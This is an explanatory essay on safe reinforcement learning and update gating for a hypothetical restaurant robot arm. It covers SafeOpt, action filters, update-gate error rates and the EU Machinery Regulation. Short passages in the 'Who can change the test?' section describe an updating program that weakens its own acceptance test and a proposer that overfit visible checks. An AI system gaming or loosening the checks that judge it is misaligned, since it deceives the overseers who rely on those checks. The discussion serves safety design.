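A proof of safety depends on a model of how the robot moves, and that model may need an update. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, address this with verification-preserving model updates. Each of their models combines equations of motion with a control program and a formal proof that the program keeps the system safe. An update that changes the equations qualifies only if it also changes the control program and produces a new proof.

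Engineers usually prepare several such models in advance. The robot then takes only actions that are safe under every model still consistent with what it has observed. When its movements contradict a model, the software discards that model. One version of the algorithm gives priority to actions that would help rule models out.

Suppose the restaurant arm can slow down at 2, 3 or 4 m/s², depending on the state of its brakes, and the engineers prepare a model for each. From 1 m/s, it would need 25, 17 or 12.5 centimetres to stop. The arm must therefore stay at least 25 centimetres from people until a measured stop rules out the weakest brakes, after which it can work closer. It doesn't have to test short stopping distances near anyone.

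The proof holds only if one of the prepared models is accurate. If worn brakes slow the arm at 1.5 m/s², it needs 33 centimetres to stop, and none of the three models allows for that. Monitoring software may detect the mismatch, but perhaps only after the arm has failed to stop in time.

### Who can change the test?

A program that both proposes updates and controls the test could get more of them accepted by making the test easier. This can happen without any intent if the program searches for changes that raise the acceptance rate, because lowering the threshold is one of the simplest it can find.

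*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a robot that revises its own operating rules between missions. The revisions can change task templates, the choice of tools and recovery procedures, but not model weights. Before release, a revision must keep all existing safety requirements, do no worse on a fixed set of checks, improve a measure chosen beforehand, and be authorised. The checks include awkward situations such as out-of-date sensor evidence, repeated requests and interrupted missions. The updating program is not permitted to weaken the acceptance rule, the robot's lower-level safety controls, or the check that decides whether a task is complete.

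An accepted update takes effect only at the start of a new mission, and the robot can return to the previous version if the update fails.

RegenHarness includes a plan for evaluating these updates but no measured results. Its demonstrations, in which a four-legged robot inspected a warehouse and walked a circuit, tested how the robot carries out missions. They don't show that the acceptance rule catches harmful revisions.

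Protecting the rule also doesn't stop a program from learning to pass the particular tests. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the program that proposed revisions couldn't edit the evaluation, yet with 10 cases it still produced a champion that did much better on those cases than on a second set. The researchers could see this because the program had never received the second set or its results. A restaurant could do the same by withholding some test tables from the updating program and replacing them once their results have influenced a decision.

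## How much learning the checks cost

The restaurant arm has less time to practise if it spends its nights testing candidate policies. The update gate that Qin and colleagues tested ran 60 extra episodes in every round. At 500 steps each, these add at most 30,000 steps, or 15%, to the 200,000 that their four policies trained on per round. On the restaurant arm, 60 two-minute episodes would take two hours. The arm can recover some of this time by training on the test episodes afterwards, as long as the next test uses new ones.

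Checks can slow learning in three other ways. A filter that blocks many actions leaves fewer informative trials, and it may keep out the failures that a safety critic needs. A constraint also makes the optimisation problem harder, because the learner has to find a policy that does the job well without breaking the rule. And some checks make certain behaviour impossible to discover, however long the robot practises. (An update gate can also throw away learning that has already happened, when its test is too weak to recognise a real improvement.)

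None of this includes the performance lost to the safety rule. If the owner limits the arm to 0.3 m/s near guests, it will clear fewer glasses per hour even with a perfect policy. Only losses beyond that are due to the check.

### Behaviour the robot never discovers

The clearest example comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for tuning a system without ever trying a dangerous setting. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to robots with several safety constraints and tested it on a quadrotor. The task is to

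maximise f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i,

where x is a setting such as a speed, f is performance and g_i is a safety margin. The robot doesn't know these functions in advance. It can only try a setting and take noisy measurements.

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that engineers know is safe. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process updates its estimate of each margin, with a lower and an upper confidence bound. A new setting x joins the safe set if the set already contains some setting z for which

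l(z) − L · |x − z| ≥ 0.

Here l(z) is the lower bound on the margin at z, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the setting changes. Even if the margin shrinks at rate L all the way from z to x, it is still at least zero at x.

Suppose the restaurant arm is learning how fast to carry half-full wine glasses. The margin is the distance the wine stays below the rim, and it changes by at most 1 centimetre for every 0.1 m/s change in speed. The engineers know that 0.20 m/s is safe.

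| Speed tested | Lower bound on the margin | Fastest speed now certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 2.0 cm | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.40 m/s | 0.8 cm | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.48 m/s | 0.2 cm | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.50 m/s | 0 cm | 0.50 m/s |

Between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s, the wine sways in time with the arm and spills. At 0.9 m/s it doesn't, and the margin is a comfortable 1.5 centimetres. This would be the best speed, but the arm will never try it, because certifying 0.9 m/s from 0.5 m/s would require a margin of 4 centimetres at 0.5 m/s, and there is none. More trials won't help, because the speeds in between are unsafe.

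A gap can also appear where every speed is safe. If the true margin at speeds between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s were 0.1 centimetres and the arm could measure it only to within 0.2 centimetres, the lower bound on the margin would be negative and the expansion would stop at the same place.

Within the region it can reach, SafeOpt limits its trials to settings that could still turn out to be the best and settings where a good result would enlarge the safe set, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains. It usually tries the most uncertain of these. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the constant L, which engineers may not know, and certifies a setting whenever the model's own lower bound is above the safety threshold. The expansion of the safe set then depends on how well the model's assumptions fit the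 robot.

These changes don't remove the basic limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal of such methods as finding the best setting within the largest safe set they can reach from the start. *GoSafe* (2021) also runs experiments outside the settings it has certified, and stops them early if the robot gets too close to leaving the states known to be safe. But its proof guarantees finding the best setting overall only if that setting is in the safely reachable set.

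The problem gets harder when the robot has to travel through the states it explores. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires a safe route to each new state and back, as do Shinde and colleagues. A robot that could roll down a ramp but not back up would have to leave the bottom unexplored, even if the bottom was safe. Shinde and colleagues also calculate a cautious and an optimistic version of the safe set. The difference between them shows where another measurement might allow the robot to explore more states.

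Learned policies have the same limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among those it can reach from a known safe policy through a continuous series of safe ones. The paper adds that a larger safety reserve can split a connected region in two. An engineer who slightly increases the reserve may therefore lose a whole family of good policies, not just the few closest to the safety limit.

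The most direct remedy is a second starting point. An engineer could have the robot carry glasses of water at 0.9 m/s in an empty dining room, then add that speed to the initial safe set. Someone still has to risk the first trial, but a spill in an empty room does no harm.

### A budget delays discovery instead

A weaker rule lets the robot occasionally try a bad setting, as long as its total expected reward after every attempt is at least (1 − α) times what a trusted baseline policy would have received by then.

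Suppose the baseline clears 80% of glasses and α is 0.1. Each baseline attempt adds 0.08 glasses to the arm's allowance. An attempt with an untested setting might clear nothing, which would use up 0.72 glasses of the allowance. The arm therefore needs nine baseline attempts before each attempt with an untested setting.

Wu and colleagues worked out the price of such a rule in 2016 for the simplest case, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between K alternatives and a baseline. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after T attempts is at most about

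√(K · T) + K / (α · μ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. The first term is the ordinary price of exploring, and the second is the price of never falling far behind. With ten alternatives and a baseline of 0.8, the second term is 125 when α is 0.1 and 1,250 when α is 0.01. It hardly grows with time, whereas the first term is about 316 after 10,000 attempts and 3,162 after a million. In the long run, the rule costs little.

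Under a budget, the arm in the wine example could save up enough allowance to spill some wine at 0.6 m/s and eventually discover that 0.9 m/s works. SafeOpt applies its limit to every trial, so it can permanently exclude the best setting, whereas a limit on the total only delays finding it. However, the budget treats a spill as lost reward that later successes can make up for, which may be acceptable for wine on a tablecloth but is a poor rule for hot soup next to a child.

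### Restricting only movement towards a hazard

Some learning is lost because filters restrict the robot more than they need to. ATACOM, a filter for robots whose equations of motion are known, gives each constraint a slack variable, which measures how far the robot is from the limit. As the slack shrinks, ATACOM scales down movement both toward and away from the limit, so a robot that has come close to a hazard also has trouble getting away from it.

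*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a version called ATACOM-DC. For each proposed action, ATACOM-DC first compensates for the way the robot would drift without any command. It then calculates which limits the action would bring the robot closer to, and applies only the constraints for those limits.

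Suppose the restaurant arm is 4 centimetres from a guest's hand, and the original filter cuts speeds there to a tenth. If the policy outputs a retreat at 0.3 m/s, the arm moves at 0.03 m/s and takes two seconds to back away 6 centimetres. With the directional version, it takes a fifth of a second. The guest is safer, and the arm returns sooner to a region where it can practise freely.

Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC in simulation with 15 random seeds. The tasks were air hockey, with either a seven-joint KUKA arm or a simpler arm moving in a plane, and a quadrotor task that required following a moving target around an obstacle. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original filter in every task and generally performed better by the end of training. Its violations were lower or about the same, except in the first stage of training, when it let the robot move more than the original filter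 did. Both filters kept violations close to zero. In the KUKA task, faster movements may have caused small violations because the filter's model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

The benefit of the directional rule was less clear when the filter had to learn the constraints from data. It sped up learning in planar air hockey when the policy controlled the arm's velocity, but it had no clear effect when the policy controlled acceleration.

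This is good evidence that part of the usual slowdown is avoidable. The directional version lifts restrictions only on actions that were already safe, so with a perfect model it keeps the original guarantee. But it cannot help much when the robot's task requires moving towards the hazard, as the restaurant arm does when it reaches for a glass beside a guest's hand.

### Staying safe under every plausible model

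A learner that plans with a model of the robot has to decide how to treat the model's uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues' method keeps M models that are all plausible given the data, and it accepts a policy only if

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every model m.

As before, J_c is the expected safety cost and d is its limit. The method calculates the cost in each model f_m, and Δ is a margin for the models' remaining error. If five models of the restaurant arm predict costs of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 and the limit is 5, the method rejects the policy because one plausible model predicts a cost of 9, even though the average of 3.8 is below the limit.

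The reserve can be large enough to limit learning. For a given model error, the formula that guarantees safety makes the reserve grow with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length quadruples the reserve. Using more models allows a smaller reserve but takes more computing.

The method also requires each new policy to pass through situations where the models are uncertain enough, so that caution doesn't stop exploration. This requirement has no effect when the policy that looks best already passes through such situations. When no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends.

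In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method came close to the best performance and stayed within the safety limit in every round, over five seeds. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than an earlier safe method that only explored for its first three or five episodes. These experiments used smaller reserves than the earlier method needed.

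For more complicated robots, Vignola and colleagues replaced the statistical models with five neural networks, which the safety proof does not cover. Over 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, this version stayed within the limit throughout training. A similar learner without the extra caution exceeded the limit in some tasks. On the cart task, using more networks increased the safety margin but slightly reduced performance.

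The hardware test used the same kind of remote-controlled race car as Wendl and colleagues' experiments. The car first learned from 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 commands a second. It then practised for 75 episodes, with three seeds. Its reward rose above the starting policy's while its average cost stayed within budget. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

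The car therefore improved without exceeding its limit, though that limit allowed light contact with the tyres, as did the one in Wendl and colleagues' test. The experiment didn't include a car that learned without a safety limit, so we can't tell how much speed this one lost because of the check. It also needed a safe policy and seven minutes of data before it could begin.

### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

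It would be convenient to summarise the trade-off in one number. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use the ratio

ρ = percentage reduction in safety cost / percentage reduction in reward,

with both reductions measured against a learner that ignores safety. They developed a method called SafeQIL, which learns from 40 human demonstrations without being told what the safety constraints are. It lowers the value of situations that don't resemble the demonstrations.

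The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode after training, over three seeds in four simulated tasks.

| Task | Learner that ignores safety | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator | SafeQIL's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 reward, 49.2 cost | 5.3 reward, 34.2 cost | 11.4 reward, 0 cost | 0.38 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.8 reward, 392.2 cost | 27.1 reward, 29.3 cost | 24.3 reward, 0 cost | 1.71 |
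| Press buttons | 19.5 reward, 299.3 cost | −3.8 reward, 70.1 cost | 14.1 reward, 0 cost | 0.64 |
| Push a box | 1.5 reward, 245.4 cost | −0.6 reward, 57.2 cost | 7.5 reward, 0 cost | 0.54 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92%. But a robot that did nothing would cut both reward and safety cost by 100% and score exactly 1, which is better than SafeQIL's score in three of the four tasks.

The ratio also fails at the other extreme. In the box task, the human demonstrator earned five times as much reward as the learner that ignored safety, and had no safety cost. Because the reward went up, the percentage lost is negative, so the best performance in the table gets the worst score, −0.25. A method that cut safety costs by 1% and reward by 0.1% would score 10, far above one that cut safety costs by 90% and reward by half.

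The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 points to every episode in the box task would not change which policy is better, but it would raise SafeQIL's ratio from 0.54 to about 4.2.

Papadopoulos and Vouros address another weakness, the large variation between seeds. They calculate a second ratio from a pessimistic cost (the average plus one standard deviation) and a pessimistic reward (the average minus one standard deviation). In the button task, an imitation method called SAC-GAIL leads SafeQIL by 0.68 to 0.64 on the ordinary ratio but trails it by 0.34 to 0.39 on the pessimistic one. Neither ratio includes the violations during training.

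The separate figures are more informative than the ratio. The human demonstrator did all four tasks without any safety violations, so much of what SafeQIL lost came from the difficulty of learning rather than from the safety rules. Researchers could report reward and violations side by side throughout training and include a robot that stands still for comparison.

### The filter that stopped the robot

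Qin and colleagues show that a safety score can be badly misleading when nobody checks whether the robot can still do its task. They built an action filter for a simulated robot with one or two arms. The filter limited speed, kept the gripper inside the workspace, and stopped the arm near a keep-out zone. It looked almost perfect when judged only by violations.

The keep-out zone was a 10-centimetre square in the middle of the workspace. The software added a margin of 8 centimetres on each side, making it 26 centimetres across, and the arm had to pass through that area to do its work. Inside it, the filter replaced the whole action with zero, so the arm couldn't back out.

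A second mistake made the filter block every action, wherever the arm was. The filter looked up the gripper's position under a name that the simulator never filled in, so it received zeros and treated the gripper as being at the centre of the keep-out zone. The original evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task.

Qin and colleagues then gave the filter the correct position and repeated the test, running 50 episodes per task with the filter and 50 without it. They deliberately inserted unsafe commands, such as excessive speeds and movements towards the edge of the workspace.

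| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Reduction | Actions replaced with zero | Success without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0%, 0% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0%, 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Sort three objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
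| Fit a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2%, 0% |

The filter removed 98% to 100% of violations on the five single-arm tasks because the arm barely moved. It did worse with two arms because it tracked the position of only one of them.

The success rates are weak evidence that the filter reduced performance. Four of the tasks used untrained policies that would have failed anyway, and the trained stacking policy also failed every time without the filter. Only the two-arm task had any successes without it, and its 2% rate was one episode out of 50, so the drop to zero could easily be chance. The share of actions the filter discarded is stronger evidence, since a robot can't pick anything up while its commands are zero.

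The experiment also doesn't measure whether the filter would slow learning, because the filter never ran during training. If it had, nearly every executed action in the replay buffer would have been a command to do nothing.

Two simple tests would have exposed the mistakes. The first is to check whether the filter passes a movement that engineers know is good. The second is to compare the position the filter receives with the position the simulator reports. The restaurant's engineers could run the first test by replaying last month's careful deliveries and counting how many the filter would have stopped.

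### Can checks speed up learning?

Defenders of safety checks can reply that a robot without them also wastes time. It has to wait while people clean up its messes, like the robot that tipped over the milk carton, and it explores movements that could never be useful.

The best evidence that a filter can help learning comes from Magliano and colleagues' air hockey task with the KUKA arm, which the same learning algorithm could not learn without the filter. In the simpler tasks, learning with ATACOM-DC was generally as fast as learning without a filter, or faster. The filter already included the arm's equations of motion, its joint limits and the table's position, so the learner did not have to discover them. This suggests that an accurate filter can help by supplying information, but it doesn't show that blocking actions helps in itself, since the unfiltered learner never received the same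 information in another form.

The unfiltered learner reached a higher final performance with the quadrotor and in the acceleration version of planar air hockey, but its final policies still broke the constraints. A robot that had to obey the constraints couldn't use those policies, so the difference in performance is mostly due to the constraints rather than the filter.

The argument about resets and damage is plausible, but these experiments barely test it. A simulator resets instantly and nothing in it breaks, so a learning curve plotted against training steps doesn't show the time a filter might save. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on manual resets, which are difficult in practice, but they do not measure how many resets the safety limit avoided.

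A rough calculation shows that whether a filter speeds up learning can depend on how long accidents take to clean up. Suppose an unfiltered attempt by the restaurant arm takes two minutes, and 5% of attempts break a glass that takes 20 minutes to clean up. The average attempt then takes three minutes, so the arm makes 20 attempts an hour. With a filter, the arm breaks nothing, but it moves more cautiously and takes 2.4 minutes per attempt, so it makes 25 attempts an hour. Even if each filtered attempt teaches the arm 10% less, it learns as much in an hour as it would from 22.5 unfiltered attempts, so it learns faster with the filter. If cleaning up takes only five minutes, the unfiltered arm makes almost 27 attempts an hour and learns faster than the filtered one.

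A filter is therefore easiest to justify when violations are common and slow to fix, the filter's model is accurate, and the best policy lies well inside the safe region. Clearing glasses beside people's hands does not meet the last condition. A convincing test would train the same physical robot with and without the filter, in a place where a collision could not hurt anyone, and compare performance and violations after equal hours, counting time spent on resets and repairs.

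## Deciding when to block, hold or admit

Ma and Wu's simulation showed that a valid gate can leave a robot worse off than no gate. Whether the restaurant arm's gate would do so depends on how common harmful updates are, how much damage they do, and how well the gate separates them from useful ones.

### When a gate is worth having

Let π be the share of candidate updates that are useful (here a proportion, not a policy), G their average gain, and L the average loss from the rest. The gate accepts a share α of the useful updates and a share β of the harmful ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, study language-model agents that repair code. They show that updating through a gate improves performance on average exactly when

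παG > (1 − π)βL.

Accepting everything changes performance by πG − (1 − π)L on average. Comparing the two results gives a second condition. The gate beats accepting everything when

(1 − π)(1 − β)L > π(1 − α)G.

The left side is the harm the gate prevents, and the right side is the improvement it throws away.

Suppose 70% of the restaurant arm's updates are useful, and each useful one lets the arm clear 2 more glasses per hundred attempts. The gate accepts 60% of the useful updates and 5% of the harmful ones. The table shows the average change per candidate update, in glasses per hundred attempts.

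| Loss from a harmful update | Accept everything | Use the gate | Freeze the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.1 | +0.83 | 0 |
| 1.96 | +0.81 | +0.81 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.6 | +0.69 | 0 |
| 60 | −16.6 | −0.06 | 0 |

If the loss is below about 1.96 glasses, the restaurant does better without the gate. If it is above 56 glasses, the gate still lets through too much harm, and the arm should keep its old policy until someone builds a better test.

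The formula leaves out the downsides of testing. At a loss of 3 glasses, the gate is only about 0.3 glasses better than accepting everything, and delaying the arm's morning start for a test could easily outweigh that benefit.

It also covers only harm that the test can detect. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the gate accepted an instruction that had helped with one kind of repair. The agent's average score was 0.713 when it used the instruction for every task and 0.816 when it used it only for that kind of repair, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never updated. The restaurant could similarly use a new policy for tall glasses and the old one for everything else, provided the arm can reliably recognize tall glasses.

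### Injuries don't average out

Under the break-even rule, later gains can make up for any loss. Suppose the owner counts a guest's broken finger as 10,000 uncleared glasses. An update that clears 2 more glasses per hundred attempts then passes if it breaks fewer than two fingers per million attempts, and one that clears 4 more glasses passes if it breaks fewer than four. The rule lets a more productive arm injure more people, although the injured guests gain nothing from the extra glasses and restoring the old policy doesn't heal them.

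A hard limit sets a level of risk that no candidate may exceed, however large its gain. Engineers first discard every candidate whose risk might exceed the limit, then use the break-even rule to decide on the rest. A moving arm always carries some risk, so the limit can't be zero, and somebody has to choose a number.

That number should cover a period, not a single update. If each nightly update has a 0.1% chance of leading to an injury, the chance of at least one injury over a year is about 31%. Keeping the yearly chance below 1% would require a risk of about 0.003% per update, which no test of a few hundred episodes can establish. Monthly updates would allow a risk of about 0.08% each, which is still far too small to measure directly. The practical answer is to put the hard limits on speed, force and distance from people, which sensors can measure, and have the action filter enforce them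 whichever policy is in use.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also includes the reversibility of an injury among the factors used to decide which kinds of machine need stricter assessment.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Adding a second check seems an obvious way to catch more harmful updates. If two checks each miss 5% of them and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same updates, the second check achieves nothing, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Most pairs fall in between. With a correlation ρ between the errors, the share that both miss is

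β² + ρβ(1 − β),

which is about 2.6% when ρ is 0.5.

Two detectors that use the same camera will probably both fail when a sleeve hides a guest's hand. A force sensor in the arm's wrist fails in different situations, so it adds more protection than a second camera program would. Cheng and colleagues' gate combines tests the agent can see, tests hidden from it, and checks on how the program's outputs should relate to each other. These last checks don't require knowing the right answer. For the restaurant arm, engineers could move a dummy hand closer to a glass and check that the arm doesn't speed up, without deciding its ideal speed.

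Engineers can measure how much two detectors' misses overlap by testing both on episodes known to be unsafe. Suppose each detector misses 10 of 200 such episodes. If their errors were independent, they would share about 0.5 misses on average. If they share six, adding the second detector reduces the number of missed episodes only from 10 to 6.

A second gate blocks more useful updates, even when its errors are independent of the first gate's. If both gates have the same error rates, the share of useful updates admitted falls from 60% to 36%. In the example where a harmful update causes a loss of 10 glasses, the average improvement falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The second gate raises the average improvement only when a harmful update causes a loss of more than about 24 glasses.

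### A procedure for the restaurant arm

The procedure below combines the results of earlier sections. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Block at once | An action would break a limit on speed, force or distance near a person, or the sensors can't see where the arm is going | The filter slows or stops the arm, and the software records both the proposed and the executed action |
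| Quarantine | A record has an invalid signature, conflicting sensor readings, an unknown controller or a disputed label | A person or an independent sensor settles the question |
| Admit with a label | A true record shows a collision, a near miss or a human takeover | The critics and world model train on it, and the imitation policy copies only the good actions |
| Hold for more tests | A candidate's results are inconclusive, or the filter intervenes more often than before | The incumbent keeps working while the candidate goes through new trials |
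| Reject | A candidate breaks a hard limit or clearly loses an old skill | Engineers keep it for diagnosis |
| Stop all updates | Somebody gets hurt, the filter fails to prevent a violation it should have caught, somebody has tampered with the data or the gate, or the gate fails a test on known cases | Engineers look for the cause before any further training reaches the robot |

A record that triggers none of the safety checks enters the training data as usual. An updated model replaces the current one only if it stays within every hard limit, keeps the old skills and has been shown to be an improvement.

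The software should check whether a record is true before checking whether the recorded behaviour was dangerous, because a safety label doesn't correct a false record.

Suppose the robot records 300 episodes in one evening. The camera froze in two, so the software quarantines them. Waiters took over in five, and in another the gripper brushed a sleeve below the force limit. The software admits these six with labels and the remaining 292 without. The candidate trained that night clears 4 more tall glasses per hundred and handles short ones as well as before, but the filter now intervenes 5 times per hundred attempts instead of 2. Although the candidate has touched nobody, the engineers hold it because the increase may mean it has learned to rush. They review those interventions and run more trials before the arm uses it.

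How readily to hold a record or an update depends on what is lost by waiting. Keeping a suspicious record in quarantine for a week takes little more than storage, while holding a good update delays better service by a week. But a quarantine that nobody reviews distorts the estimated risk just as deleting the records would. It needs a deadline and a count of how many records it holds from each kind of situation.

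A stop applies to all updates because the events that trigger it cast doubt on the gate. If the filter missed one violation, or somebody tampered with the success checker, the gate's other recent decisions may be wrong too. Stopping updates leaves the current policy running, so if that policy hurt a guest, the arm also has to stop working near people. Before updates resume, engineers should find the cause, trace the records and policies that passed since the fault began, and show that the repaired gate catches known bad cases.

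### Setting the thresholds, and resetting them

A detector can give each episode a danger score, and the gate can block episodes that reach a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using 100 unsafe episodes that people have labelled and that the detector has never trained on. If they set it at the fifth-lowest of the 100 scores, a new unsafe episode has a 5/101 chance, just under 5%, of scoring lower and getting through. This holds on average for any detector with continuous scores, provided the new episodes come from the same mix of situations as the labelled ones. To reach a target of 1%, engineers need at least 99 labelled unsafe episodes, with the threshold at the lowest score.

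The break-even rule can help choose the target for an update gate. Suppose a looser threshold would raise the share of useful updates accepted from 60% to 80%, but also raise the share of harmful ones from 5% to 15%. The extra useful updates would add 0.28 glasses on average, and the extra harmful ones would subtract 0.03 times L, the loss from one harmful update. Loosening the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if L is less than about 9.3 glasses. The hard limits stay the same either way.

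A threshold that worked in the first month can become wrong even if the gate's error rates don't change, because useful updates may become rarer as the arm improves. If only 20% of candidates are useful instead of 70%, and L is 10, the gate in the example accepts an average of 0.24 glasses' worth of improvement and 0.40 glasses' worth of harm per candidate. The arm then gets worse on average, and the gate would have to accept fewer than 3% of the harmful candidates to break even.

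Engineers can't learn what share of candidate updates are useful from the adopted ones alone, because the gate selected them. They could run a longer test, with a dummy hand, on a random sample of rejected candidates, which would also show how many useful updates the gate rejects.

New gripper pads, a different camera, unfamiliar glassware or a changed action filter can make current episodes differ from the labelled ones. Each is a reason to label fresh episodes and set the threshold again. The fresh sample should include episodes that the gate refused, to guard against the gradual drift that the attacker exploited in Kravchik and colleagues' work.

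### Who may change the gate, and what to report

As with RegenHarness's updating program, the training program should not be able to weaken the gate, including its stop conditions. A waiter should be able to stop the arm or suspend updates at any time, since a mistaken stop loses only some work. Loosening a limit can hurt someone, so one engineer should propose the change with evidence and another should approve it. Tightening a limit is usually safer, but it can do harm if it makes the arm halt in a doorway or excludes all data on wheelchair users.

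A report on a gate should give its two error rates separately, with the number of cases behind each. "It caught 19 of 20 known harmful updates and accepted 12 of 20 known useful ones" is much more informative than "95% effective". The report should also break the rates down by situation and present them alongside task success, filter interventions, rollbacks, the size and age of the quarantine, and the hours spent on tests.

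*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao and colleagues, defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits during both learning and operation, so violations during training and testing should be counted. It also warns that reducing human help can lower costs but undermine safety. Fewer takeovers could therefore mean that the arm has improved or that the waiters have stopped watching. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, recommends reporting how complete the logs are as well as how often a system breaks its constraints. That would suit robots too, since a missing log can hide a violation.

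### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but a robot arm in a restaurant would have to comply. The Regulation does not explicitly require an admission gate or an update gate, but several of its provisions affect a robot that keeps learning.

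The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine's behaviour is meant to change. According to the Regulation's introductory recitals, it should also cover software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. Nightly retraining must therefore be in the safety case from the start.

The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions in that assessment. It must design the control system so that neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. "Operators" includes people who adjust, maintain or clean the machine. If raising the arm's speed cap near guests from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s could endanger them, neither its training program nor the restaurant's staff should be able to make that change.

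Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the Regulation requires these records to be kept for one year. A log of interventions and new safety-software versions must cover five years. These logs are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so they are separate from the replay buffer, and removing a collision from the training data would not justify removing it from the log.

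Independent assessment is compulsory for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure a safety function. This would probably include a learned safety critic that decides when to stop the arm, but probably not a policy that only chooses how to pick up glasses, behind a fixed speed and distance filter. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the last filter simple and fixed.

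The Regulation is less clear about safety critics that engineers train and then freeze, because it doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". *Physical AI* and similar surveys treat training and operation as separate stages. However, Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that models can count as self-evolving even if they stop learning before deployment, though this is a commercial reading with no official status. The recitals exempt software that can't learn or evolve and that only executes programmed functions. A frozen critic fits the first condition better than the second.

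Following a technical standard doesn't replace the independent assessment. According to the EU machinery expert group's draft minutes from April (MEG, 2026), manufacturers of some other high-risk machines can certify their own products if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, but an outside body must assess machines in the category that includes self-evolving safety systems. In April the European Commission was still preparing its first decision listing standards under the new Regulation, and the official guide was unfinished. A robot standard such as ISO 10218-1, which Thumm and colleagues used to define a safe stop, can therefore help in designing a filter, but following it doesn't establish that a learned filter complies with the Regulation.

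An update can also create new legal duties. A change legally counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a risk that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the affected parts assessed again. Retraining the arm on more glasses, as planned, would not normally qualify, but teaching it to carry pans of boiling soup could if the arm then needed a new guard and changes to its safety controls.

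The Regulation also requires that software and data critical to compliance be protected against corruption, which could include a safety critic's training data. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission in January to delay this requirement and the five-year log until December 2027, partly because the relevant standards were not ready. The amendments the EU adopted in July kept the January 2027 date.

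Under those amendments, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's high-risk requirements have not applied directly to machinery since 27 July 2026. This is the more important change for admission gates, because those requirements include quality criteria for training data. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, argues that this leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection in the meantime. That criticism is too broad, since the Machinery Regulation already restricts what a machine may change while it learns. It is stronger on training data, because until the new requirements apply, manufacturers must protect critical data from corruption, but no equally specific rule for machinery covers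 whether accurate records are suitable for a robot to learn from.
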